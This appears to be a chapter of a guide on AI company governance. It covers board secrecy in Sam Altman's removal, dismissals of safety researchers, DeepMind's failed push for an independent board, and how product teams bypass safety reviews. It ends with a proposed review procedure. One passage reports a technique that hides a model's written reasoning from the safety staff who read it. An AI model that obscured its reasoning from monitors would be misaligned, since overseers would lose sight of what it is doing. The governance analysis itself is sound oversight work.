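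Leaders sometimes negotiate without telling their staff, as DeepMind's founders did in their talks with Google. Negotiators concede more readily in private because they don't have to back down in front of an audience. But employees' support is often the negotiators' greatest source of leverage, and employees can't support talks they don't know about, or object if their leaders trade away something that matters to them. A reasonable compromise is to disclose that talks are happening but keep the offers private. In many countries, the law also requires companies to consult a recognised union about some changes, and antitrust law restricts what rival laboratories can agree, even if their aim is safety.

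Confidentiality is hardest to justify when it hides a decision from the person it targets. That person is often the only one who can point out a mistake, although a powerful person with advance warning can hide evidence, punish witnesses or persuade the decision-makers one at a time. Boards have wide freedom here. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that year that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. An oversight officer has much less standing to act by surprise. The officer can investigate a suspicion without announcing it, but if the officer halts a training run, the team needs to know immediately why it stopped and how to appeal.

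In all four cases, declining to discuss something is different from giving a false answer to a direct question. Colleagues who catch an overseer lying will also doubt that overseer's next safety finding.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used most of these kinds of secrecy in November 2023. Much of the story has since been told under oath because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist and a former director, gave a deposition on 1 October 2025.

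Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, though he resisted the word "planning" because the idea had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which eventually happened after a series of departures. After discussions with Sutskever, the independent directors at the time, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, asked him to collect screenshots that supported his complaints. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo.

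Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it might leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

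Toner, one of the directors, testified that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal, and McCauley said that directors doubted they could trust what the chief executive told them. The Verge (2026) reported that Toner also said the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. Altman told the jury that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

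The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reports that Brockman resigned, hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, the largest investor, moved to hire Altman. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. On 20 November, Hetzner and Ivanova's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Sutskever deeply regretted his part and was also threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned within the week.

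During that weekend the directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, Toner publicly disputed his account, writing that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Both were recalling conversations from almost two years earlier, and their disagreement is a reason for some caution about the parts of his testimony that nobody else has confirmed.

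Sutskever called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. At the trial in May 2026, he added that their legal advice "wasn't very good", according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*.

Sutskever's memo was also weak in the section that matters most for safety oversight. There he accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's safety review before release. When a lawyer asked whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever said he didn't know. He had believed Murati without speaking to the colleague whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo either, because it hadn't occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

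If the accusation was true, the release bypassed a required review, and this was probably the best safety reason the board had. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation at the trial. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, testified that if the allegation was true, no board should tolerate the conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. An afternoon of phone calls in 2023 might have established whether the accusation was true.

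After Altman's return, a law firm investigated the affair for a special committee of the new board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after the investigators found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That wording leaves open whether the old board was entitled to remove him. The Washington Post reported, according to Transformer, that employees could not share information with the investigators confidentially, which would have deterred anyone who feared reprisals. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the trial did not settle whether Altman deserved to lose his job, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission.

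### Why the removal failed

The board's secrecy may have led people it surprised to rally to Sam Altman, but those who knew most about his removal also changed sides. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning, and *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying that "surprises are bad". Murati had supplied the evidence, and Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with her, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. She became interim chief executive and then publicly supported his return. Sutskever wrote the memo, voted for the dismissal and changed sides within three days.

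Secrecy probably did harm less directly, by keeping the plan from people who might have found its flaws. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A few senior people outside the group could have told him otherwise, though any of them might also have told Altman about the plan.

Another explanation is that the board had no public reasons ready. If so, undecided people would have asked for reasons, heard nothing useful and drifted towards Altman. Nadella's testimony fits this well. He agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive, but said he never got a specific answer when he asked why the board had fired Altman. He is not a neutral witness, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had an interest in who ran it. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that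 he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, though he called this making suggestions. There is no good evidence on how many employees would have stayed loyal to a board that explained itself.

The board could have kept its plan from Altman until the last minute and still published a detailed explanation an hour later. But its evidence came largely from Murati, and publishing the screenshots would have exposed the person it had just put in charge. The directors may have had to choose between protecting their source and convincing their staff. Checking her claims with other witnesses might have given them evidence they could use without exposing her.

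The third explanation is that employees and investors had enough power to reverse the decision whatever the board told them. If so, even someone who fully accepted the board's reasons would give in once staff and investors threatened to leave. Sutskever is the best test because he knew the reasons better than anyone. He testified in 2026 that he had reversed course because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed, and he still described Altman's conduct as an obstacle to any grand goal. The threat was also easy for employees to make because Microsoft was ready to take them in, so they could leave without giving up their work or their colleagues.

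Sutskever recalled that when executives told the directors that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her view may have been a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, but hardly any employees agreed with it, and the directors could not run the company without them.

The power of staff and investors explains most of the failure. The lack of public reasons probably made the revolt larger and faster, and secrecy did harm mainly by leaving the board unprepared. The year Sutskever spent waiting for votes made this worse, because the directors did not use it to line up a lawyer, check their facts or prepare a statement to staff. Anyone planning a decision in secret should first work out who could undo it by leaving, and write down what those people will need to hear on the first day.

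### Secrecy used against overseers

Companies also use confidentiality to control the people who check them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, wrote that he had given up equity so he could criticise OpenAI in future. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

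A developer has good reason to guard its technical secrets, but a ban on criticism also covers opinions. Ordinary confidentiality rules can also weaken a warning. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reasonably complained that they offered few details, but people actually bound by such agreements could hardly have offered more. A confidential channel to someone who can examine the details, such as a board committee, partly solves this problem.

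OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. By his account, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses, the company first gave him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security, then dismissed him over a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

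The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026 are better documented. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published a story about a new technique that supposedly made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its written reasoning, which safety staff read to see what a model is doing. OpenAI began looking for the source. Investigators suspected that staff had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help examine the Hugging Face breach. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called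 the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

Each gives a different reason. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had worked on a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after getting permission to discuss it with him, and that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says her only stated offence was reading an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked IT staff to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

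OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what their public letter describes. According to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and the company keeps individual employment matters private. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was only one reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

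Some evidence favours the company. All three staffers had posted openly about the dangers of AI in September, and on the 11th Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI tolerated this criticism before it fired them, which suggests that it wasn't simply trying to silence its critics. Unreleased model designs are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a safety researcher who leaked one would make it harder for later overseers to get access.

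But OpenAI has not said what the further breach was or, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, whether it told the three about it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* argues that staff learn little from the company's denial of retaliation, because a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it. The letter by Korbak and colleagues says OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outsiders during the breach investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description of those rules as clear. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers did things that the company had tolerated until a leak made it nervous.

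OpenAI could answer these doubts without publishing personnel files. Directors on the Safety and Security Committee could read the evidence, hear from the three and tell staff whether safety concerns had played any part. A company that does this before dismissing an overseer will also find out whether its case convinces anyone outside management.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed the sensitive details before sharing a document, but neither made the final decision on what counted as sensitive. An overseer in their position should get written approval for the exact text. Overseers should also avoid disappearing messages. Korbak calls these basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect against stolen phones. But they left him and Balesni unable to show investigators the chats that might have cleared them, and deleting messages when a lawsuit is likely can break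 the law.

Companies can remove much of the danger by writing confidentiality rules in advance. When Anthropic made its access deal with METR in autumn 2026, it told employees to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as model architectures. Employees therefore do not have to guess whether they may talk to METR.

### What to disclose, to whom and when

The timings below are suggestions for a company with a safety officer and a board committee. A court order or an immediate danger overrides them.

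| Matter | Who should know, and when | What to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of a new rule or mandate | The sponsor and a few critics from the start; everyone it will bind while they can still change it | Early versions |
| A colleague's safety concern | The person who receives it at once; the people it criticises before anyone makes a finding, or as soon as the evidence is safe | The colleague's name, and details that would give it away |
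| Talks about the function's powers or independence | Staff, when talks begin, that they are happening; the terms before anyone signs | Offers and fallback positions |
| An order to halt a run or release | The team at once, with reasons and the route of appeal; the chief executive the same day | Names of sources |
| A plan to remove an executive | Directors without a conflict of interest and their own lawyers while they check the facts; the executive when the board acts; staff and investors within the hour, with specific reasons | Sources' names, and evidence that would identify them |
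| Test results and incident findings | The board committee in full; outside assessors under written rules; the public in summary at release, or once the company has fixed the flaw | Instructions for causing harm, model designs, open security holes |
| Dismissal of someone who does safety oversight | The committee before it happens; the person at the meeting, in writing; staff soon afterwards, with the committee's view on whether safety concerns played a part | Private details about the person |

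## Bargaining for an independent board: DeepMind and Google, 2013 to 2021

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. When they began negotiating its sale to Google in 2013, they wanted Google's money without giving Google sole control of that technology. For the next eight years they tried to get a board with outside members and real powers. The two sides twice got as far as detailed terms, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement.

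The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book may lean towards Hassabis's view of events. Hal Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, is a useful check. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for it, and Hodson relied on 25 other sources, most of them anonymous.

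### The safety terms of the sale

DeepMind did not urgently need a buyer. Hodson reports that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had outlined a way to fund research by designing games. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who was not in the negotiations, told The Guardian that as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the highest. He thought DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board.

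That promise was firmer on paper than it looked from outside. One of Hodson's sources described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, that put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an ethics board. Alex Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis has also said the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

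The agreement was hard to enforce. DeepMind and Google signed it as separate companies, but after the sale Google owned DeepMind, and the founders who would have had to complain about a breach worked for Google. The founders could have demanded an outside trustee with the right to sue, and a contract that named the board's outside members and fixed its voting rules and meeting dates.

Google might have walked away, since few buyers would pay £400 million for a company and let an outsider sue them over how they used it. DeepMind would then have had to find other investors or sell to a bidder who cared less about safety. But with cash in the bank and another offer available, the founders were better placed to take that risk in 2013 than at any later time.

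### The ethics board meets

Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted the board's meeting in August 2015 at his rocket company, SpaceX. Mallaby treats the meeting as a failure. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk came away believing that Google was not serious about safety. That December he helped to found OpenAI, so an outsider whom Google had invited to help supervise DeepMind was now backing a competitor.

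In January 2016 Hassabis told The Guardian that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its main purpose at that stage was to educate its members. A year later a spokesperson was still talking about the time it took to bring outside experts up to date. According to Mallaby, however, the founders already knew that the arrangement was not working.

The founders could have told their staff this and asked Google for a new board by a fixed date. That would have embarrassed Google just as they were hoping for a better deal, and might have cost them goodwill. Choosing outsiders with no stake in AI, such as retired judges, would have made it less likely that a member would start a rival. But these outsiders would have needed to learn even more about AI, and Google could have dismissed their objections as uninformed.

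### A board of nine

Google's reorganisation under Alphabet gave the founders a second chance. They proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the DeepMind and Alphabet members each voted as a block, either side would need two of the independents for a majority.

This makes the choice of independents the most important term in the deal, because whoever appoints them, or can leave a seat empty, has a large say in the result. With one independent missing, the board could split four to four. A tie would block a project that needed the board's approval, but it would let a project go ahead if the board had to vote to stop it. The founders would have needed a rule requiring board approval for important uses, and a way to keep Alphabet from delaying appointments to empty seats.

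In 2016 the negotiations produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that is written before the contract and is usually not binding. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products. His objection was reasonable, because a board that could withhold DeepMind's research could delay improvements to Google's main business, and Pichai would be held responsible for the results without controlling the board's decisions.

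Pichai's objection might have been met by a narrower board that controlled only systems above some agreed level of ability and left Google free to use everything else. The original agreement was similar, since it covered only AGI technology. But the two sides would have argued for years over where to set that level, and the board might have had nothing to do until after the most important decisions had been made. Google's most advanced models are now often also its main products, so even a narrow board would eventually have faced the same objection.

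### Project Mario

The founders' campaign for independence was code-named Project Mario. They planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion.

Hodson reports that DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £282 million in 2017, or about $360 million. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted less than three years and the full $5 billion almost fourteen. In practice the money would have run out sooner, because the cost of training models was rising quickly and Alphabet's own companies, which paid DeepMind £54 million that year, might have stopped paying.

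Money alone could not have freed DeepMind either, because Google was its only shareholder. Either Google had to agree to give up control, or the founders had to resign and start again without the technology they had already built. The investors mattered mainly because they made it possible to start again. A funded new laboratory would have greatly strengthened the founders' bargaining position, because they would have had somewhere to go if the talks failed.

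But they decided never to threaten to leave. That meant Google would keep DeepMind and its staff on the existing terms if the talks failed, so it lost nothing by delaying.

A threat to leave would probably have been credible. Many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, according to Hodson, and rivals such as Facebook would gladly have hired them. Threats to resign helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal at OpenAI in 2023.

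The founders still had good reasons not to issue an ultimatum. Hassabis's shares from the sale were probably worth around £100 million, and he had to stay to collect them. Larry Page, a Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to DeepMind, and an ultimatum might have ended that. Anyone worried about a race to build AGI should also hesitate to start another competitor. If Google had refused, the founders would have had to carry out the threat or lose credibility.

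They could have taken a less drastic approach by getting Hoffman's offer in writing, telling Page about it privately and setting a date for the talks to end. This would have shown Google that they could leave, without an explicit threat. But Google might have seen the fundraising itself as disloyal.

In June 2017 the founders told their staff about the planned independence before they had secured it. Announcing an outcome early can put pressure on the other side, but only if the other side suffers when it fails to happen. The founders, not Google, would have had to explain a failure to their own employees, and Google now knew how much they wanted a deal. If they had disclosed only that talks were under way, rumours would have spread and some people might have left, but the founders could still have changed their demands.

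By 2018 the two sides had new terms, which included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years. The $1.5 billion a year was about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The deal collapsed after an executive left. Large deals often need one person to push them through, and the founders might have reduced that risk by asking the boards of both companies to approve a shorter agreement as soon as they had one. It could have covered only the independent board's membership and its right to see research, leaving the money for later, though Alphabet would probably have used the delay to bargain down the $15 billion.

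The money was also a source of control, because a parent company that pays by the year can stop paying when it dislikes a decision. The board would have been more independent if the parent had paid a large part of the sum in advance, but few companies would hand over billions of dollars on those terms.

### The health panel and Google's distrust of outsiders

DeepMind did set up one working body of outsiders. In 2016 Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health, the division building an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The Guardian reported that the panel, whose members included the editor of *The Lancet*, would meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman promised that members would be unpaid, sign no contract and be free to speak about what they found.

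DeepMind's health work needed supervision because its app, Streams, used confidential medical records. The app was first meant to spot patients at risk of acute kidney injury. In July 2017 Britain's data privacy regulator found that a partner hospital had broken the law in handling patients' data, and DeepMind's health work drew heavy criticism (Fortune, 2019).

Mike Bracken resigned from the panel in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than oversight. They said he had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without managing it, and that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. If the account is right, Suleyman refused to accept outside directors even though he was one of the founders who wanted Google to accept them.

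Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, told Hodson that it provided "more radical governance" than Bracken expected because members owed no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Huppert and Bracken were describing different powers, since the panel could embarrass DeepMind in public but had no vote on the company's actions.

That difference mattered in November 2018, when Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the transfer did not allow other Google products to use the data. The reorganisation went ahead. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, Google disbanded the panel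 in April 2019. In August, Fortune reported that DeepMind had placed Suleyman on leave.

Google's leaders distrusted outside board members. Musk had served on the ethics board and then gone to a rival. The health panel's members could criticise the company in public without bearing any of the consequences. Google had also set up its own outside panel on AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, but cancelled it in April 2019 after critics attacked some of its members. After this, an executive could reasonably expect outsiders on DeepMind's board to leak secrets or cause a scandal.

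Bracken's proposal would have answered much of this. Directors can vote, but they must keep the company's secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, so a director could not easily have left to build a competitor. The founders could have offered Google independents bound by those duties and tried the arrangement first on the health panel. The public would have lost critics who could speak freely. A rule that the company must announce whenever it overruled the independents would have preserved some of that openness, though Google would have resisted it.

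### When the talks ended

Mallaby's narrative winds down in 2019, but Alphabet did not call off the talks until late April 2021, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that May, summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's leaders had proposed several structures, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use, but they ended up with an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

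The two dates may describe the same failure. The generous terms of 2018 could have been dropped first, while weaker proposals stayed under discussion until Alphabet formally refused them. The people closest to the talks may also have given up hope in 2019 and remembered that as the end. The choice of date affects any estimate of how long such a negotiation takes. Counting to the later date, almost four years passed between the announcement to staff and Alphabet's final answer. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses throughout and wanted more commercial value in return.

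The delay also changed whom DeepMind was negotiating with. In December 2019 Pichai, who had objected to the board in 2016, took over from Page as head of Alphabet while continuing to lead Google.

### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had at first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, so that nobody would need to rely on Google's good intentions. He came to think this was the wrong thing to ask for and decided to put his energy into building real trust, so that he would be "at the table" to help decide safety questions when they came up.

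The best argument for his view is that the proposed board would have had no power over Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory. In April 2023 Google merged the two laboratories and Hassabis took charge of both (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). An independent DeepMind might have had excellent rules while Google built its most powerful models elsewhere, whereas by staying Hassabis gained influence over all of them.

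Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026, asks what that influence achieved. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had dropped its ban on AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. When the Pentagon pressed AI companies in 2026 to allow all lawful uses of their models, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee it. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, and Turner never heard back from the senior staff. A few weeks later Google signed a contract for classified work that, according to Turner, contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected.

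Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and he could not see what Hassabis argued in private. But he had expected much more from someone with that much access. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, had publicly opposed the use of AI for autonomous weapons, and Turner had urged him to threaten to resign. Turner guesses that Dean never did. If so, executives at Google chose not to make threats, as the founders had nearly a decade earlier.

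An executive's influence inside a company also lasts only as long as the company wants that person in the role. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google abolished the separate chief executive's post, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai. An engineer there told Nolan, for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

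Google disputes that Hassabis has lost influence, calling his new role an expanded one and saying that the laboratory keeps its autonomy in research. Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'* reprints a memo in which Pichai wrote that Hassabis would go on advising on models and research. He may well still be persuasive. But Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* cites a Reuters source who said that leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed the change because they expected Gemini to follow the needs of products more closely. If they disagree with Hassabis about a release, he will no longer have the authority of running the team that makes it.

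This does not prove that the founders' board would have done better. According to Hassabis, the sale agreement ruled out military use in writing, but Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. Google could argue that the old promise does not cover Gemini because a merged laboratory built it, but no independent body is responsible for deciding whether that is right. Written rules and personal influence both failed at Google because nobody outside the company's management could insist on either.

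Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. An insider can help create these while still in a strong bargaining position. Hassabis's position may have been strongest in April 2023, when Google was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI and wanted him to lead the merged laboratory. He could have agreed only if Google appointed a safety officer whom Pichai could not dismiss alone, or required outside approval for military contracts. Google might have given the job to someone else, leaving Hassabis with less influence over its models during the next three years. But he lost the post in 2026 anyway, and the rules might have remained in force after he left.

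## Running reviews that teams do not bypass

DeepMind's founders never got the board they wanted, so nobody knows whether Google's product teams would have brought their work to it. Teams elsewhere have bypassed existing review bodies. Bypassing means going ahead without a required review, or with one that is too late or too short to matter.

### The GPT-4 test in India and the GPT-4o launch

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of their shared technology. Late in 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who gave up OpenAI shares to keep his right to criticise the company, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024 that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop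 a wider launch.

Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had run one without the board's prior approval. OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it. Neither company seems to have announced a new rule in response. A year after the test, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which set a written approval process for OpenAI's own models but could not bind a partner.

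The joint board relied on product teams to submit launches for review, and a team running a small trial in one country may not have thought of its trial as a launch. Part of the remedy is to block the company's systems from serving a model to outsiders until an approval is on file, so that the team has to ask, whatever it calls the trial. OpenAI adopted a similar control in October 2026, when it began terminating agent workloads that lacked a safety case.

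OpenAI gave its testers only a week to review GPT-4o in May 2024, and launched the model the day before Google's developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that an analysis after the launch put the model above OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's safety report that August rated this risk as medium, which its framework allowed.

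OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. When senators wrote to Altman about the Post's story, he repeated an earlier pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing to safety and offered a US government institute early access to OpenAI's next major model. Neither promise included a minimum length for reviews. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

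### How a busy review team invites bypass

Teams probably bypass reviews more often because there is too little time between finishing the model and launching it than because managers set out to evade them. The simple queue below uses invented figures to show how quickly that time can run out.

Suppose one team carries out reviews one at a time. Each takes two weeks on average, though some take much longer than others, and requests arrive at random. Let u be the share of the team's time in use. On average a new request finds u/(1−u) requests ahead of it, counting the one in progress, and has to wait for all of them. The average wait is therefore

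u/(1−u) × the length of a review

| Share of reviewers' time in use | Reviews a year | Average wait | Wait plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 80% | 21 | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 90% | 23 | 18 weeks | 20 weeks |

Increasing the number of reviews from 13 to 21 a year quadruples the wait. If every review took exactly two weeks, the waits would halve, but launches tend to bunch before conferences, which makes the waits longer again.

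A frontier developer can easily reach these numbers. One that releases a major model every 110 days and reviews each at four points already produces about 13 reviews a year, and smaller models add to that. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, Sol and Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

Suppose a product manager plans to launch in four weeks, but the safety review will take ten. The manager can ask the chief executive for an exemption, or call the launch a trial and go ahead. Each bypass shortens the queue for other teams, so waiting times improve while the safety team checks less. A head of safety who reports only waiting times to the board may be presenting skipped reviews as good service.

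To respond quickly, a review team has to be free about half the time, which will look like waste to whoever sets its budget. Reviewers can spend that time building tests, as long as they can put the work down when a request comes in. Adding a second team also shortens the wait. With 21 reviews a year on one shared list, the average wait falls from eight weeks to under three days, because a request waits only when both teams are busy. But either team must be able to take any review, and a specialist in pathogens cannot stand in for a specialist in hacking.

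Companies can also move staff into safety work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic shifted dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over a few months, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. Many of them will never review a model, but a transfer like this can still shorten a review queue by adding reviewers and leaving fewer people producing things to review.

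Sorting requests by risk works nearly as well as hiring. If 15 of the 21 reviews need only a two-day check, the team is busy about 35% of the time instead of 80%, and the average wait falls to less than a week.

A deadline does not shorten the queue. If 80% of the review team's time is in use, about four requests in five would miss a limit of ten working days. Under the model mandate, late cases go to the chief executive, who would then decide most launches without the safety officer's answer. The officer should report the share of reviewers' time in use to the board committee every quarter, and the committee should treat a share much above half as a reason to hire.

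### The procedure, step by step

This version fits the model mandate and uses two tiers. The time limits are starting points.

| | Short check | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes | Updates to a released model that keep every safeguard; access for a few more users of the same kind | A large training run; first use by staff; first use by outsiders, including a partner's trial; removal of a safeguard; publication of weights |
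| Evidence from the team | A list of what changed; results on the last version's tests, old and new side by side | The same, plus tests for dangerous abilities, attacks on the safeguards, records of behaviour in internal use, and outside testers' findings |
| Time limit | Two working days | The test period agreed before training, then ten working days |
| Who decides | The reviewer on duty | The safety officer, and the board committee at the highest level of risk |
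| If the limit passes | The change waits, and the officer decides | The change waits, and the chief executive decides in writing |
| Appeal | To the officer, within the week | To the chief executive, with the officer's reply going to the committee |
| Record | Evidence, pass marks, decision and name of the decider | The same, plus conditions, objections and any override |
| After release | Reviewers pick one change in ten and examine it fully | The officer compares real incidents with the review's predictions after 30 and 90 days |

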